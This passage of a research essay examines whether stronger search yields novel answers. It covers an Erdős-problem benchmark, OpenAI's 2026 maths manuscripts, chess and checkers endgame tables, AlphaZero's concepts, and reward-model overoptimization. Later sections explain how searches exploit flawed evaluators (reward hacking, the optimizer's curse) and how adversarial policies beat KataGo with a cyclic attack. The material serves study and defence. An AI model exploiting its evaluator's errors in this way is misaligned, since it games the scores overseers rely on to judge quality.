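The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost more than $65,000 each. Every successful attempt on those three problems cost more than the $300 limit, which suggests that longer attempts helped. Astra solved two of the three only once in three tries, so repetition helped too. More spending found more solutions, but the rate can't be estimated reliably because the extra attempts varied in budget and set-up, and some went to problems Astra had already solved.

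The failures are weak evidence about what more search could reach. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, about three each, and solved none. After three failures on one problem, the success rate per attempt on that problem could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

Nor did the more expensive solutions clearly contain less familiar ideas. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. It says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. Astra's proof is short enough to sketch:

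1. Suppose the graph has m edges. Take every ordering of its points, and in each one count the points joined by an edge to the first. Over all orderings the total is $2m(n-1)!$.
2. For any tree with k points, an inductive argument shows that this total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$ plus a term that counts copies of the tree.
3. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, that term is zero. Then $2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!$, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

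The proof is new, but its method, counting the same thing in two ways, is standard in combinatorics and would be familiar to a student. By contrast, Bloom considers the solution to problem 571 the hardest of the five and says mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

Further attempts at a solved problem sometimes produced different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 appear to be essentially the same. More samples can therefore add variety after the first correct answer, though a pass/fail check does not favour less familiar proofs.

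According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through a release by OpenAI earlier that month. A newer model may have contributed more than extra spending on Astra would have, but OpenAI did not follow the benchmark's rules, so its results can't be compared directly with Astra's.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

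On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculate in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of the results are counterexamples and that most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. In May, Gowers took reassurance from the fact that the model had found a counterexample, but these results weaken that reassurance if the proofs hold up.

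OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. These results therefore did not need an enormous search for each problem. But only ten of the proofs come with prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the others had.

Much of the release remains unverified. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three preprints within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that affected two related ones, and adds that OpenAI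 revised 14 other manuscripts.

The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

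Lean checks proofs exactly, but only against the formal statement it is given. In September, OpenAI released a claimed solution, with a Lean certificate, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the certificate does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

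According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, comparing the proof with published literature would overstate how new it was.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction, and mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи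 в математиката* reports that OpenAI released Lean versions of both proofs, but that independent review was still to come.

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically sound, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviews it. Nobody outside OpenAI and the committee can yet judge whether the proof is correct or whether its ideas are new.

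Even published proofs can be hard to assess. Information Age describes a mathematician who found one of the October papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that AI labs were producing papers that people could barely follow. An unreadable proof may contain a new idea or a familiar one in an unfamiliar form, and mathematicians can't determine which from a Lean certificate.

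## When more search leads back to familiar answers

Some searches can finish, unlike the search for new mathematical arguments. Once a search has determined the value of every option, more computing power can't change which options are best. Board games provide the clearest examples. Chess also has five centuries of recorded play, so researchers can check whether engines' choices become more or less like human ones as the engines get stronger.

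### Working backwards from the end of the game

Programmers have completed the search for every chess position with up to seven pieces on the board, counting the kings. They use retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards:

1. List every legal position with a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark a position as lost if the player to move is in checkmate.
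3. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more positions change. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, so the program looks up the new position's value in a table it has already finished. The resulting endgame table gives exact values to check against for the positions it covers.

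King and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 positions for each side to move, but each extra piece multiplies the number by roughly 60 or more. There are about 424 trillion seven-piece positions and about 90 times as many with eight pieces. Work on the complete eight-piece table continues.

Even a complete search can leave several winning moves to choose from. A chess endgame table that records only wins, draws and losses gives no reason to prefer one of them over another. If the table also lists the number of moves to checkmate, a program using it may start a mating attack immediately. If it instead lists the number of moves to the next winning capture, the program may take a rook first. Both moves win, so whether the program plays the more familiar one depends on what the programmer chose to count.

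### A draw that experts expected and a win they had missed

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved, after 18 years of intermittent computing, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as grandmasters had conjectured for decades. The team used retrograde analysis to build tables covering all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, and combined them with a forward search from the start of the game. Checkers players must capture when they can, so games soon reach positions in the tables.

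The team also compared the proof's main lines of play with published human analysis. They found no errors in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis. However, they had started the forward search along a "best" line from the human literature, which steered it towards positions people had studied. This weakens the agreement as evidence that search leads back to familiar play. The draw does not depend on where the search started, but the proof shows only that a safe strategy exists. There may or may not be equally safe but stranger ones.

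In chess endings, search gave less support to expert opinion. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up for a lone knight against two bishops, and for more than a century players generally considered the ending a draw. In 1983, Ken Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though it can take 66 moves. The rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The chess authorities made exceptions for some endings, then withdrew them as even longer wins were discovered.

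With more pieces, some forced wins take over 500 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move win and wrote that a grandmaster understands such play no better than a beginner. People can check each move against the table, but nobody has found a plan that explains the sequence.

A table can also confirm the accepted result while containing unfamiliar moves. Players knew that a queen normally beats a rook, and in 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to prove it against one of Thompson's tables. The table's defence was so unlike a human's that Browne failed to win within 50 moves. He then studied the ending and won a second game on the fiftieth move.

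Experts probably did better on checkers because they had more practice with its openings. Tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves, so strong players have to know many openings well. Chess endings without pawns are rare, so mistaken opinions about them could last for a century. Even checkers has unfamiliar positions after the opening. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one with ten pieces in which the forced win takes 279 turns, counting both players' moves.

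### How often engines choose the human move

Researchers can count how often an engine picks the move that a person played, even in chess middlegames, for which no complete table exists. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared engines with players on Lichess, an online chess site. It grouped games by player rating, from 1100 to 1900, and tested each engine on about 500,000 positions per group. It left out the first ten turns of each game, so memorised openings could not account for most of the agreement.

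They tested three families of chess engine. The first was Stockfish, a traditional engine that at that time scored positions with rules written by experts. They varied how many turns ahead it looked. The second was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, for which they used networks saved at different stages of training. The third was Maia, the chess imitation networks that Jacob and colleagues later used. The table gives each engine's highest agreement with any group of players.

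| Engine | Highest agreement | Players' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, middle version | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Limiting Stockfish's depth comes close to a clean test of search power, because its rules for scoring positions stay the same. The rate at which it chooses the same moves as people falls between depths 1 and 5, then rises to its highest level at depth 15. At every depth, Stockfish agrees more with stronger players. At depth 15, it matches players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than those rated 1100. For Leela, training is the search, and the strongest version agrees with people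 far more than the weakest.

In Jacob and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Maia and a similar network for Go agreed with people slightly more at first and then less as search gained influence. The difference is probably that these networks already played like people and had little room to become more humanlike, whereas Leela began with random moves and became more humanlike as it learned to avoid terrible ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that adding a small tree search to Maia cut its agreement with people by 5 to 10 points. That is a bigger loss than Jacob and colleagues found with careful settings, so it also matters how a program combines search with what its network has learned.

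An engine's moves can change with deeper search even when its rate of agreement with people stays steady. Stockfish chose different moves at depths 11 and 15 in 31% of positions, yet its highest rate of agreement with people differed by only half a percentage point between those depths. The extra search must have moved it away from human choices about as often as towards them. The strongest Leela and the deepest Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions, barely more often than Leela matched 1900-rated players. Two strong engines can therefore differ from people in different ways, and when they choose different moves in a position with only one best move, at most one of them is right.

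Leela and Maia matched people's moves more often when one move was clearly better than the rest. Many such moves are obvious, like recapturing a piece. When several moves are about equally good, an engine can choose an unusual one without having discovered anything.

These percentages understate how conventional the engines are. Even Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained only to predict human moves, was right just over half the time, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves. The percentages also measure agreement with amateurs, and when an engine disagrees with an amateur, it may be choosing a move that any grandmaster would play.

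### The openings AlphaZero rediscovered

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any human opening it played had to come from the search. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them often in training.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracked this process over a million training steps. The untrained network gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. After about 25,000 steps, it had identified the two most popular human choices, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, and it adopted them soon afterwards. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four main replies to the king's pawn move, all of them standard in human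 play, rose from 20% to 80%.

After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, AlphaZero also briefly favoured a familiar idea, advancing White's queen's pawn, before switching to the usual human choice of developing a knight. By about 128,000 training steps, McGrath and colleagues could predict its evaluations using piece values close to those in beginners' books.

They measured variety by entropy, the average surprisal of a choice under the distribution it came from. A choice among 20 equally likely moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits.

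| First moves by White | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 7 to 8 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero narrowed its range of moves while people widened theirs, so the two became more similar. The remaining difference may have little to do with chess, because AlphaZero's training games included random noise that kept some probability on every move.

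Four training runs that differed only in their random starting point disagreed about how Black should reply to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. Two gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin Defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to the more traditional advance of the a-pawn. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. People long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Vladimir Kramnik, a world champion who co-wrote the paper, made it fashionable. Depending on the run, someone who saw only one could have concluded that it had rediscovered tradition or independently corrected it.

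### Ideas missing from human play

AlphaZero could favor the same openings as people and still have learned middlegame ideas that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside the network.

Schut and colleagues started with pairs of continuations from AlphaZero's tree search, one chosen and one rejected. As the network processes a position, it produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these numbers that consistently separated the chosen continuations from the rejected ones. Each direction was a candidate concept that might be guiding AlphaZero's play.

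Most such directions mean nothing useful, so each candidate had to pass two tests.

- **Teachability:** They picked positions that strongly expressed the concept and used them to train a weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept only if this student then chose more of the stronger version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty:** They ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which its activations varied for each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than those from human games. This removed a further 27.1%.

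If the second percentage refers to the candidates that passed the first test, about 1.7% of all candidates passed both. The candidates all came from contrasts between AlphaZero's own chosen and rejected lines, so the high pass rate on novelty doesn't mean that most of what AlphaZero has learned is new to people. The novelty test also compares patterns inside AlphaZero's network. It can identify a pattern that appears only weakly in human games, but it can't rule out that some grandmaster already understands the idea and rarely gets to use it.

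Schut and colleagues then turned the concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. The players first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
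|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages fit tests of only 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The fourth player's gain would then be a single puzzle. Pooled, the scores would rise from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time if the puzzles were independent, but they weren't. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles or from getting used to the test. The players also failed to learn one of the concepts. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the human study as preliminary and its result as a proof of concept.

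The low first scores are good evidence that the puzzles required moves that even elite players often miss. The players improved after only a few examples, which suggests that at least some of the underlying ideas were close to what they already knew. By Gowers's measure, they were only a short series of hints away from the solution.

The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the teachability test had already removed nearly every candidate. Some of the discarded candidates were surely noise. Others may have been real ideas that the student network could not pick up from a few examples, and the study can't distinguish the two. Correct play can also be impossible to explain, as in the 262-move endgame win.

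Learning also changes the reference distribution. When grandmasters adopt an engine's idea, the idea's surprisal falls even though the engine plays as before. If people study a search whose power stays fixed, it will therefore look less novel over time unless it keeps finding new ideas. Ideas that nobody can learn stay unfamiliar for longer because they don't enter human practice this way. If people absorb the useful discoveries quickly, a growing archive of machine play may contain many unprecedented moves but few surprising ones.

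### What decides the direction

Four conditions seem to explain most of the differences between these cases.

Whether stronger search leads back to familiar answers depends partly on how close existing practice is to the best possible. If people already make the best choice, a perfect search can only find that choice or one equally good. Checkers experts were right that perfect play ends in a draw, so the proof confirmed their opinion. The older view of the chess endgame with two bishops against a knight was wrong, so a strong enough search was bound to disprove it.

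A search can exhaust a small space, as Mankowitz and colleagues did when they proved that no shorter routine of the allowed kind could sort three numbers. A large space may contain better answers that nobody has tried, but its size doesn't guarantee any. Checkers has an enormous number of possible positions, yet perfect play still leads to the expected draw.

When many answers are equally good, the tie-breaking rule matters more than search power. Suppose ten moves all win and people habitually play one of them. An engine that picks among the ten at random will depart from habit 90% of the time, and making it stronger won't change that. An engine that samples from a model of human play and accepts the first winning move will usually return the habitual one.

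When a search selects only for performance, nothing pushes it away from a familiar answer that is also the best. Novelty search and quality-diversity methods reward variety, so they keep looking for unfamiliar behaviour after they have found a good solution.

Novelty also depends on the errors a search makes, because a bad move can be as unfamiliar as a good one. Suppose that people's usual move is best in 60 of 100 positions, and a rarer move is better in the other 40. The rarer move has a prior probability of 1 in 100 in 20 of those positions, 1 in 10,000 in 15 and 1 in a million in the last five. The second column below shows the discoveries made by a search that samples moves independently and always recognises these improvements when it samples them. The third column assumes that the search also wrongly rejects the usual move in some of the 60 positions where it is best, but does so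 less often as it gets stronger.

| Candidates compared | Discoveries | Errors | Total departures from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 30 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| 100,000,000 | 40 | 1 | 41 |

The total number of unusual moves barely changes, even though most of them are mistakes at first and almost all are good later. This could partly explain what happens as Stockfish searches deeper. With more errors at the start, the total would fall, as it did for Leela, and with none it would rise. Counting unusual moves therefore can't show whether a search is making discoveries unless someone also checks how good those moves are.

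### Where novelty levels off

In this example, the number of discoveries rises quickly, then slows and stops at 40, the number of positions where a move better than the habitual one exists. This limit depends on existing practice, and the amount of search needed to approach it depends on how rare the better moves are. If most of the remaining improvements are very unlikely under the prior, the curve can look flat for a long time before it rises again.

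Different domains appear to be on different parts of such a curve.

| Domain | Effect of more search so far | Apparent position |
|---|---|---|
| Chess endings with up to seven pieces | None, because the tables are complete | Flat |
| Multiplying 3×3 matrices | No method with fewer than 23 multiplications since 1976, but many new ones with 23 | Flat in quality, still rising in variety |
| Chess openings | A return to mostly familiar openings | Nearly flat |
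| Chess middlegames | Ideas that world champions could still learn from | Probably rising slowly |
| Multiplying 7×7 matrices | A new record modulo 2 in 2026 | Rising |
| Free-form circuits and detectors | Many layouts outside the standard templates | Probably early in the rise |
| Open mathematical problems | More solutions, with no clear trend towards less familiar ideas | Uncertain |

Only the first row is based on a proof. In the others, a plateau might mean that no better answers exist, that they are very rare, or that the method can't generate them. The later rows are even harder to interpret, because most of the evidence comes from successful searches that also differ in method, and few researchers have measured unfamiliarity while increasing only the amount of search.

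The limit a search reaches applies only to the space of options it explores, so enlarging that space can allow further progress after results have leveled off. AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, for example, needed complex numbers, which AlphaTensor's search had excluded.

In chess endings with five pieces, for example, the longest forced win runs for more than 80 moves before a capture or a pawn move. The table of these endings is complete, so more computing will never find a longer one. Adding a sixth piece raises the figure to more than 240, and a seventh raises it to more than 510.

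## Why scores and tests fail on what a stronger search finds

A complete endgame table gives the correct result for every position it contains, so a chess program can rely on it however strange the winning move looks. Most searches have to use an evaluator that makes mistakes, so comparing more candidates turns up more good ones but also more that the evaluator overrates.

### The optimizer's curse

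Even an evaluator that is right on average will tend to overrate the candidate that a search picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

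The table extends the example to larger searches. In its last two columns, the options' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors.

| Options compared | Winner's score if all are worth zero | Winner's score if values vary | Winner's true value if values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

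When values vary, more search still pays, because the winner's true value keeps rising. But it is only half the winner's score, and the gap between them grows with every extra candidate. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which in this example means shrinking each score towards the average by the factor

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

where $X$ is the true value and $Z$ the error. Here the factor is one half.

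If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking them corrects the analyst's expectations but doesn't change the choice. Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others, as is usually the case when some candidates are familiar and others are not. Suppose a search compares 100 familiar designs, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. True quality varies in the same way in both groups. On average, the top-scoring unfamiliar design scores 5.6 but has a true quality of about 1.1, while the top-scoring familiar design scores 2.8 and has a true quality of about 2.2.

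A search that uses these scores without correcting them will almost always return an unfamiliar design, with about half the quality it could have achieved. Unfamiliar designs win because the evaluator's scores for them are less reliable, even though they are no better as a group. Some of the novelty in a search's output can therefore come from scoring errors.

### Errors that nobody has measured

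To shrink a score correctly, an engineer needs to know how large its error is likely to be. The engineer can find this out within the tested range by comparing scores with known results. There are no such results outside that range, so the errors may be large, and nobody knows their size or direction.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) illustrate this with answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in an evaluator's training data, the evaluator may learn to prefer longer answers without limit. A strong search will then return answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and his colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

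Ordinary noise makes a stronger search gain less than its scores indicate, but it doesn't make the results worse on average. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality. So if true quality falls while the score rises, either the errors don't meet these conditions or the search has left the tested range. Heavy-tailed errors, which are mostly small but occasionally enormous, can cause such a fall because a larger search is more likely to encounter an enormous one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that these errors can also spoil training on human feedback.

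An evaluator's low average error on a model's ordinary answers is weak evidence that it scores rare answers accurately. Suppose its typical error over ordinary answers, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is $\varepsilon$. An answer that the model gives with probability $q$ has weight $q$ in that average, so the error on it could be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.01, the evaluator could be wrong by 0.1 about an answer with a probability of 1 in 100, and by 1, the whole scale, about an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

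Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* In the worst case, every method of choosing among a model's answers loses at least about a quarter of that amount, however much computation it uses. Most rare answers will not be scored so badly. But drawing more samples gives rarer answers more chances to be chosen, and the rarer an answer is, the less the evaluator's average accuracy guarantees about its score.

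### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly answers can be selected by an evaluator's scores before those scores stop being a reliable guide to quality. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a network trained to score answers as people would, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they selected answers by the smaller models' scores and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

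For best-of-n, true quality relative to an ordinary answer followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, measured in nats. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the evaluator's failures catch up. Gao and colleagues think $b$ mostly reflects answers outside the evaluator's training range. They settled on the formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they went on to draw 60,000.

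With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$. The earlier best-of-n formula converts these distances into numbers of samples.

| Samples | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

These constants are illustrative, and the last two rows go beyond any search that Gao and colleagues ran. In this example, ten samples get 83% of the possible gain, and drawing seven times the best number loses only 5% of it. The decline is slow because best-of-n moves away from the model's ordinary answers only gradually as it draws more samples. But the evaluator's score still keeps rising, so the search has no internal sign that it has passed the peak.

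Reinforcement learning doesn't limit divergence in this way, because each training step starts from the already changed model. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Quality again rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula, $d(a - b\log d)$. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so one can't compare the two methods by divergence alone.

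A stronger answer-writing model did not make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. Larger evaluators had a smaller $b$, which allowed more selection before quality fell.

The averages also hide erratic results on single questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the search returned "A sponge" with ten samples. With 100, it returned an answer about a tornado, which the small evaluator scored far higher than "A sponge" and the large one scored far lower. With 30,000, it returned an answer about a pothole, which the large evaluator rated slightly above "A sponge". The large evaluator was itself only a stand-in for human judgement, and many people would disagree with that last rating.

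### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. These methods still overoptimize because the model learns from a limited set of preferences.

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n samples, gets worse once n passes a threshold, and they observed this on school maths problems. They also built an alternative that does not get worse with more samples. It discounts high scores on unlikely answers, and beyond a certain point it stops optimising for higher scores. The decline therefore comes from choosing the top-scoring answer, and a search that chooses differently can draw more samples without getting worse.

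Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If an evaluator learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and the search may move at most $K$ nats from the original model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

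The $\log M$ has a simple explanation in their idealised model, where the qualities of different answers are independent. The comparisons therefore give no information about any answer outside them, so such an answer is on average no better than a random one. A search can gain only by choosing among the answers in the data, of which there are at most $2M$, and the best of $2M$ normally distributed values grows only with the square root of $\log M$.

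The model is too strict, because real evaluators generalise to new answers, but it matched the experiments well. Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per question. The 500-fold increase in data multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. For their smallest evaluator, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. In practice, $K$ should grow with $\log M$. If a search becomes much stronger while its evaluator's data stays the same, the extra strength will go into exploiting the evaluator's errors.

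Retraining the evaluator on new data from the region the search has reached should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining it $k$ times during the search adds an amount proportional to $\log k$ to the final quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization but that each round brings a smaller gain.

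A more troubling result concerns how engineers choose an evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. As in the earlier studies, a larger model supplied the reference ratings. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with the judge that answered at once was better at its peak.

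Training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy on the fixed stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. But the writer that learned from this judge reached an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run, while a writer that learned from the untrained judge ended at 542. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Even so, accuracy on the fixed stories did not predict how the judges would perform on stories written to score well with them.

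### Designing proteins unlike those in the training data

Protein designers have the same problem, with laboratory measurements in place of human preferences. They measure a property such as brightness in some variants of a protein, train a model to predict it from the amino-acid sequence, and search for the sequences with the highest predictions. The search is meant to go beyond the training data, because the aim is to beat every variant measured so far, but it also picks up sequences that the model overrates. Materials researchers run the same risk when they search for stable compounds using an approximate model of energy, and the evolutionary search that piled up carbon atoms at a single point was an extreme case.

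*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), by Fannjiang and colleagues, gives designers a reliable range of uncertainty for each prediction. The method extends conformal prediction, which in its simplest form measures a model's errors on examples it was not trained on and uses them to set a margin around new predictions. With 99 such examples, a designer who wants the range to contain the true value 90% of the time uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. The simplest form works only if the new protein comes from the same source as the examples, and a protein that a search picked for its high prediction does not.

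The remedy is to weight each protein by how much more likely the search was to propose it than the original sampling was. Suppose the 99 measured proteins all have a weight of 1. If the new design has a weight of 5, the margin has to widen to the 94th smallest error. If it has a weight of 20, the method cannot give a finite margin, because the measured proteins provide too little evidence about designs of this kind. The margin therefore widens as the search moves away from the data, and can become too wide to be useful.

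"Feedback" in the title refers to the fact that the measurements determine the model and the model determines which designs the search proposes, so the new design is not independent of the data. Fannjiang and colleagues handle this by treating each measured protein in turn as if it were the new design, retraining the model and recalculating the weights. The resulting guarantee holds for any prediction model, but it requires knowing how likely the search was to propose each sequence. It also applies only to the average over many repetitions, so coverage for the single strangest design may be below 90%.

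### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

In the cases so far, a search exploited its own evaluator by accident. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, deliberately exploited the evaluator of another system, the superhuman Go engine KataGo. They trained attacking programs solely to beat it. Each attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

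The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until it was safe to do so, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against this patched version and got a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate was also slow to fall after Lee Sedol's move 78, though it started from only about 70%.

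The cyclic attacker was a poor Go player. It lost to human amateurs, and letting it run more than 600 search simulations per move did not help. Its strategy was unfamiliar because the search that produced it had an unusual target, the mistakes of one particular opponent. Unprecedented strategies can therefore come from a weak but well-aimed search as well as from a powerful one. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

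KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. KataGo soon beat the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The transformer reached professional strength but also lost to cyclic attacks.

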